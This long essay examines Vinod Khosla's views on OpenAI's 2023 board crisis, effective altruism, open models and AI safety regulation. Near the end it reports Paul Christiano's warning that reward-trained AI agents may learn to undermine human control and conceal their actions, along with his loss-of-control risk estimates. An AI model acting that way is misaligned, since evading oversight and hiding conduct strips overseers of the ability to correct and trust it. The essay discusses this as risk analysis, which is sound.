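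Toner testified by video that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson and Lopatto) reports that she was not surprised to discover ChatGPT on Twitter because she was used to the board not being very well informed. McCauley gave similar evidence, also by video. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She added that senior leaders at OpenAI had also raised concerns.

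Murati's testimony is more useful for judging Khosla's claim, because she had no known role in effective altruism and had worked closely with Altman. She described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Futurism reported that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Sutskever had heard of such an episode only from her.

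Murati was not a disinterested witness either. She briefly held Altman's job, then pressed for his return, and later founded a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought her documents mostly confused her own story. Since Sutskever took so much of his memo from her, their accounts are not independent. Toner, however, had grievances from her own dealings with Altman.

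Musk's lawyer told Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to or misled people. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but disagreed, according to The Mendocino Voice. On 18 May the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the legal deadline set by the statute of limitations. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had been honest or why the board dismissed him.

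### The evidence for Khosla's reading

The best material for Khosla's side came when Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Sutskever about Toner. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. Eddy also had him confirm that Holden Karnofsky, whom he associated with Open Philanthropy, was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, whose brother Dario also worked there. She was evidently suggesting that Toner favoured a competitor run by people from her own circle.

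Toner said on the podcast that the paper's substance had nothing to do with the firing. The problem, she said, was that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. In a transcript of the episode, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, she dates this to late October, only weeks before the dismissal. Sutskever confirmed that he had discussed her removal with Altman and had at one point supported it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he and Toner belonged to one ideological faction. The dispute may also explain the board's haste, because if an ally of Altman had taken Toner's seat, his critics would have had three votes out of six, one short of a majority.

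Toner's most damaging reported remark came after the firing, when executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in even more direct terms, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought the answer at the time was "definitely" no.

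The remark shows that Toner was willing to put the mission above the company's survival, but not why she had voted to fire Altman days earlier. Khosla would surely find that willingness alarming in a director, although his firm had accepted the same priority when it invested. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, pointed out that the board eventually gave way and brought Altman back instead of letting OpenAI collapse. On his reading, the directors preferred to keep the company alive.

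Sutskever also testified that, during the weekend after the firing, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, and remembered Toner as the most supportive. Toner disputed this in a public reply quoted by Marketing AI Institute, saying that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and that she disagreed with his recollection that other directors supported a merger. The talks ended quickly. Even if Sutskever's account is right, the directors had just fired their chief executive and were looking for someone to run the company, so the talks are poor evidence that they fired Altman for Anthropic's benefit.

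Effective altruism may well have strengthened McCauley's and Toner's sense of how much was at stake, and someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will tolerate less dishonesty from the person building it. This subtler version of Khosla's claim is harder to dismiss, and no document or testimony rules it out. McCauley testified that the board's doubts about its oversight were growing just as "the stakes" for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

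But a director did not have to believe in effective altruism to reach the same conclusion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that the board of a charity with OpenAI's mission should not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and misled others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that its version of the facts was true. D'Angelo's vote is stronger evidence. He received the same memo as Toner and McCauley and voted the same way, though he had no established allegiance to the movement. Most likely, distrust of Altman caused the firing, and effective altruism at most made two of the four directors take it more seriously.

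### A rushed decision and a fragile arrangement

There is much stronger evidence for Khosla's view that the board performed badly. WilmerHale found that the directors acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They believed that removing him would ease the company's internal problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI. Sutskever's memo named people the directors might want to interview, but he knew of no discussion about doing so. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

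That supports Khosla's complaint about unqualified directors better than his complaint about their beliefs. Boards with no philosophy also misjudge how staff will react, so effective altruism isn't needed to explain the mistake, even if one could say the directors misapplied it by setting out to do good and misjudging the consequences.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, drew a different lesson. He had given millions to nonprofits linked to effective altruism and invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, so he was criticising an approach he had helped to pay for. He told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. His criticism of this safeguard gives no reason to think the danger from AI is small, and if the danger is real, the safeguard's failure within five days is a reason to worry more.

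Toner and McCauley drew a similar conclusion from their time on the board and called on governments to regulate. Altman conceded part of the point in a podcast interview quoted by California Insider, saying that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this "its own kind of governance failure".

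## Khosla on AI governance and safety since the crisis

In December 2023, Khosla said of the nonprofit board's power over OpenAI, "I probably should have worried about it. But I didn't," as Mathews reported. In a May 2025 podcast interview, Masters of Scale's *Investing in the age of AI, part 1*, he recalled writing in his 2019 apology to his limited partners that the investment "makes no sense" because OpenAI was a nonprofit with no plans for a product or revenue. He seems to have worried then that a nonprofit might never make money, but not that its directors could dismiss Altman.

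Khosla remained critical of the directors after his mistake. *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk* (Robison, 2023) reports his remarks at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco on 12 December 2023. He blamed "misinformed board members applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions" and said the company was "much better off today than it was a month ago". OpenAI had kept its staff and gained two experienced directors, but its board had only three members and the investigation of the firing had barely begun. Khosla also repeated the asteroid comparison and called the risk of sentient AI killing people "sort of not worthy of a conversation".

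Reid Hoffman, the former OpenAI director, spoke at the same conference. He was glad Altman was back and called the firing "a failure of board governance". Unlike Khosla, who criticised the directors' beliefs, Hoffman criticised how they had done their job. He also thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, but said people should pay attention to the risks and join the discussion about them.

Khosla's language about the directors became harsher. His op-ed *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* blamed their "religion" of effective altruism "and its misapplication", which left open the possibility that the beliefs were sound and the directors had applied them badly. In August 2024 he told TIME that OpenAI had needed to get rid of the "EA nuts", whom he called "really just religious bigots" (Rajvanshi, 2024, *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI*). By then WilmerHale had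 attributed the firing to a loss of trust, and Toner had publicly accused Altman of lying to the board.

### The argument over open models

Khosla's dispute with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Netscape and the venture firm a16z, began in March 2024, after Musk sued OpenAI. Khosla posted in support of the company, and Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source", according to *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024). Anyone can download, modify and run an open-source AI model. Khosla asked in reply whether Andreessen would open-source the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

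Andreessen answered that the Manhattan Project had armed guards, security vetting and constant surveillance, while OpenAI had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He assumed that China was already downloading American AI research every night. He also called the analogy absurd, because AI is mathematics and not a weapon. His point about security is a good one even if the analogy holds, because if China can steal closed models, keeping them closed mainly withholds them from everybody else.

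Khosla agreed that the government should give all state-of-the-art AI "national cyber help and protection" and that this should be "required". But he would not accept slower development, because he considered enemy states a danger "orders of magnitude" bigger.

That May, at a forum on AI and defence at the US Capitol, Khosla called for locking down the leading American models. Konrad, who covered the dispute for Forbes, reported that Khosla and Hoffman both favoured "pretty light" regulation like Biden's executive order. Developers would share test results with the government, which would work on safety standards for models before their release. Khosla said his policy views and Hoffman's were in "very similar places".

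But they had different reasons for restricting open models. Hoffman feared that someone could use a freely available model to make a biological weapon capable of killing 100 million people, and that nobody could recall the model after its release. Khosla mostly wanted to keep China behind. His reason would no longer hold once China had comparable models, while Hoffman's would still apply to any sufficiently dangerous model, whoever made it.

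Gordon (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*, notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers have since released models that approach the best American ones. Many of these are open source, and Airbnb's customer-service chatbot runs on one from Alibaba. Keeping American models closed therefore no longer prevents powerful open models from being available. This does not prove Khosla wrong, because China might have caught up faster if American companies had made all their models open.

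Both investors had money at stake. Khosla's proposal would have protected OpenAI from free competitors. Andreessen's firm had led an investment of more than $400 million in Mistral, a French open-source developer, and he sat on the board of Meta, which gave away its Llama models.

Khosla set out the limits of his proposal in an October 2024 interview, *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI’s climate impact* (Albergotti, 2024). He would forbid open-sourcing "only state-of-the-art models". He said that building data centres in the Gulf states was "probably fine", but that sending them technology still in development probably was not. He admitted that he did not fully understand the region's politics, and that it was hard to say what a foreign country could learn from a model it hosted.

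### The essay of September 2024

Khosla's longest statement on AI risk is *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, a 10,000-word essay published on his firm's website on 20 September 2024. In it, he wrote that a "sentient, independent, malevolent AI" was "probably the most significant threat AI poses" and that people must take it seriously. He also called the possibility of AI rapidly escaping human control "real". Nine months earlier, he had said the subject was hardly worth a conversation.

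But elsewhere in the essay he called sentient AI a "small" risk and again ranked it far below falling behind China. The two statements are compatible if he meant that malevolent AI was the worst threat from AI itself, but that people using AI were a greater danger. If so, he had become more willing to discuss the risk but ranked it no higher than before. *AI* (Khosla, 2025), his slides for a company summit the following May, again put sentient AI in a "basket of risks" with asteroids, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

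In the essay, Khosla gave arguments for thinking the risk manageable, which the free paragraphs and longer excerpt of the op-ed do not contain. One is that AI is either powerful enough to "understand and follow our direction" or it isn't. This treats understanding instructions and following them as a single ability. Researchers who worry about loss of control generally expect an advanced AI to understand its instructions, but fear that its training will have given it other goals. Khosla acknowledged that "fully independent AI" might pose larger risks, but this argument gives no reason to think those risks are manageable.

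He also expected many AIs to exist and thought they were unlikely to all turn against humanity at once. This would be a strong protection if they failed independently. If five systems each had a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance of all five doing so would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if developers train them in similar ways and the flaw lies in the training, the chance of all five going wrong could be close to 10%. A single AI might also be able to do enormous harm.

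Khosla also argued that safety research was making progress. He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposed building AI that is uncertain about its objectives and therefore keeps seeking human approval. Russell's proposal shows how someone might build a controllable system, but it is not evidence that companies are doing so. Khosla also cited Paul Christiano, then head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, for the view that problems in alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) were "not unsolvable".

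Khosla wanted more federal money for safety research and a substantial part of university research to focus on it, because success was not "automatic or guaranteed". He also wrote that the law should require features such as "off switches", after suitable research and testing. In the TIME interview, he rejected a stricter rule that developers must be able to explain fully how a model works before deploying it. He had, however, invested in Symbolica, a British start-up whose models he said would be explainable from the outset if they worked.

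In the essay, Khosla repeated his objection that nobody could verify a treaty on AI, and added that the use of nuclear or biological weapons is obvious. But arms treaties mostly restrict making and possessing weapons, which a country can also hide. The Soviet Union secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. That history is a good reason to distrust treaties, but it weakens his contrast between weapons and AI.

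He also worried that slowing AI development would do harm. He cited a finding in The Lancet, then about 20 years old, that better primary care could prevent 6 million child deaths a year, and argued that AI could make such care almost free. The figure is out of date, since fewer than 5 million children under five now die each year from all causes. Preventing even a fraction of those deaths would be a strong reason to avoid needless delay.

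Khosla told Albergotti in October that governments could not keep up with AI because they could not match the salaries of engineers earning $1 million a year, or change policy every six months as companies changed their plans. This is a serious objection to detailed technical rules, but it also applies to his own proposals for compulsory off switches, cyber protection and closed models, because officials would have to decide which models counted as state of the art.

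### Departures from OpenAI and California's safety bill

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, and Khosla Ventures invested again. Murati had just resigned, and Sutskever and others had left before her. In *OpenAI backer Vinod Khosla on why all the executive departures*, Bergman reports that Khosla thought many of those leaving wanted to start their own companies, and that OpenAI was also reorganising to move faster. "Sam is a big fan of speed. I'm a big fan of speed," he said. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI with Sutskever, gave a different reason when he left that May, complaining that the company was putting products ahead of safety.

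OpenAI had reportedly asked investors not to back five rivals, including Sutskever's new company, but Khosla said he would "absolutely" back former employees with good plans. He told Bergman that AI had "a PR problem" and complained of doom and gloom from "Luddites".

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, three days before OpenAI announced its new funding. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, describes the bill as a safeguard against people using AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or to develop biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Khosla opposed the bill and called Wiener, its author, "clueless about the real dangers of AI", which Khosla said were matters of national security. The bill addressed some of the dangers Khosla himself had named, including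 cyberattacks and biological weapons, so he was probably objecting to regulation that might slow American developers.

### China, Trump and Altman's values

In March 2026 Khosla gave a long interview to Fortune, which published the transcript as *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026). He said the United States was in a "techno-economic war" with China. Khosla is a prominent critic of President Trump, but he said he "mostly" agreed with the administration's AI policy, then said he agreed with "all" of it.

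Khosla was probably endorsing the Trump administration's general attitude to AI, since he praised it for "less regulation and wanting to win". He can hardly have agreed with all of its policies. He had told TIME in 2024 that Biden's executive order on AI was "reasonably balanced", and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, including the most capable ones, which Khosla wanted closed. The administration had also relaxed some restrictions on technology exports to China and, Gordon reports, considered letting Nvidia sell a limited number of AI chips there.

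He criticised the same administration for neglecting people whose work AI disrupts. He wanted to tax capital gains as ordinary income and, from 2030, abolish income tax for people earning less than $100,000 a year. He therefore accepted heavy government intervention in how people share the gains from AI, but much less in how companies develop the technology. In July 2026 Musk predicted that money would not matter by 2036. Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance", and linked to his 2024 essay (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

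When asked in the March interview how he picked founders, Khosla said that values mattered most and that Altman had "great values". He pointed out that, as far as he knew, Altman still had no equity in OpenAI despite many chances to take some. This is some evidence that Altman was not running OpenAI to get rich, but it doesn't address the former directors' accusation that he had been dishonest.

Khosla thought much less of Musk's intentions. He said Musk had wanted OpenAI "like a private fiefdom" and had held its leaders "hostage". Lichtenberg pointed out that this second-hand account anticipated OpenAI's defence against Musk's lawsuit. Musk was a founder too, so Khosla evidently wanted only founders with good values to lead. But an investor can misjudge a founder's values, and then somebody still needs the power to remove that founder.

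### OpenAI's new structure and Christiano's warning

At OpenAI a nonprofit board still has that power. In 2024 Khosla told Albergotti that the nonprofit structure worked but was "more constrained", and that nobody had anticipated needing so much money. OpenAI planned to free the business from the nonprofit's control but abandoned that plan in May 2025. Under the restructuring completed that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with a duty to pursue a stated social purpose as well as profit. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the company.

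In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to that committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's judgements of its answers. Khosla had cited this method in his essay as a sign of progress. The Foundation welcomed Christiano as someone who "takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks", a concern Khosla had repeatedly mocked the previous board for holding.

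In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave subjective estimates of the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control, putting it at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He thought AI might soon automate AI research, with each improvement producing more and better automated researchers. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to undermine human control and hide what they are doing. Because developers share this training method, it weakens Khosla's argument from many AIs. Christiano thought neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he called for international coordination.

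Christiano sounded more alarmed in November. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year. That estimate included collateral damage as well as death and enslavement, so it is not directly comparable with his 4%. Wilkins thought that anyone who believed this should not be working with OpenAI. Christiano's reason for joining was that the company could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion".

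In 2024, Khosla had cited Christiano as a reason for confidence. Christiano can believe without contradiction that alignment is solvable and that companies may not solve it in time, but his views no longer lend much support to Khosla's optimism. There is no record of Khosla responding publicly to either warning, which does not show what he thinks of them.

Altman has moved away from the emphasis on speed that Khosla praised in 2024. In September 2026 he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). On 30 November, Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that Altman and Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to the intelligence of their systems, with safeguards in place before each further step. Khosla's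 objection to treaties would also apply to such an agreement, since each company would need a way to check that the others were complying.
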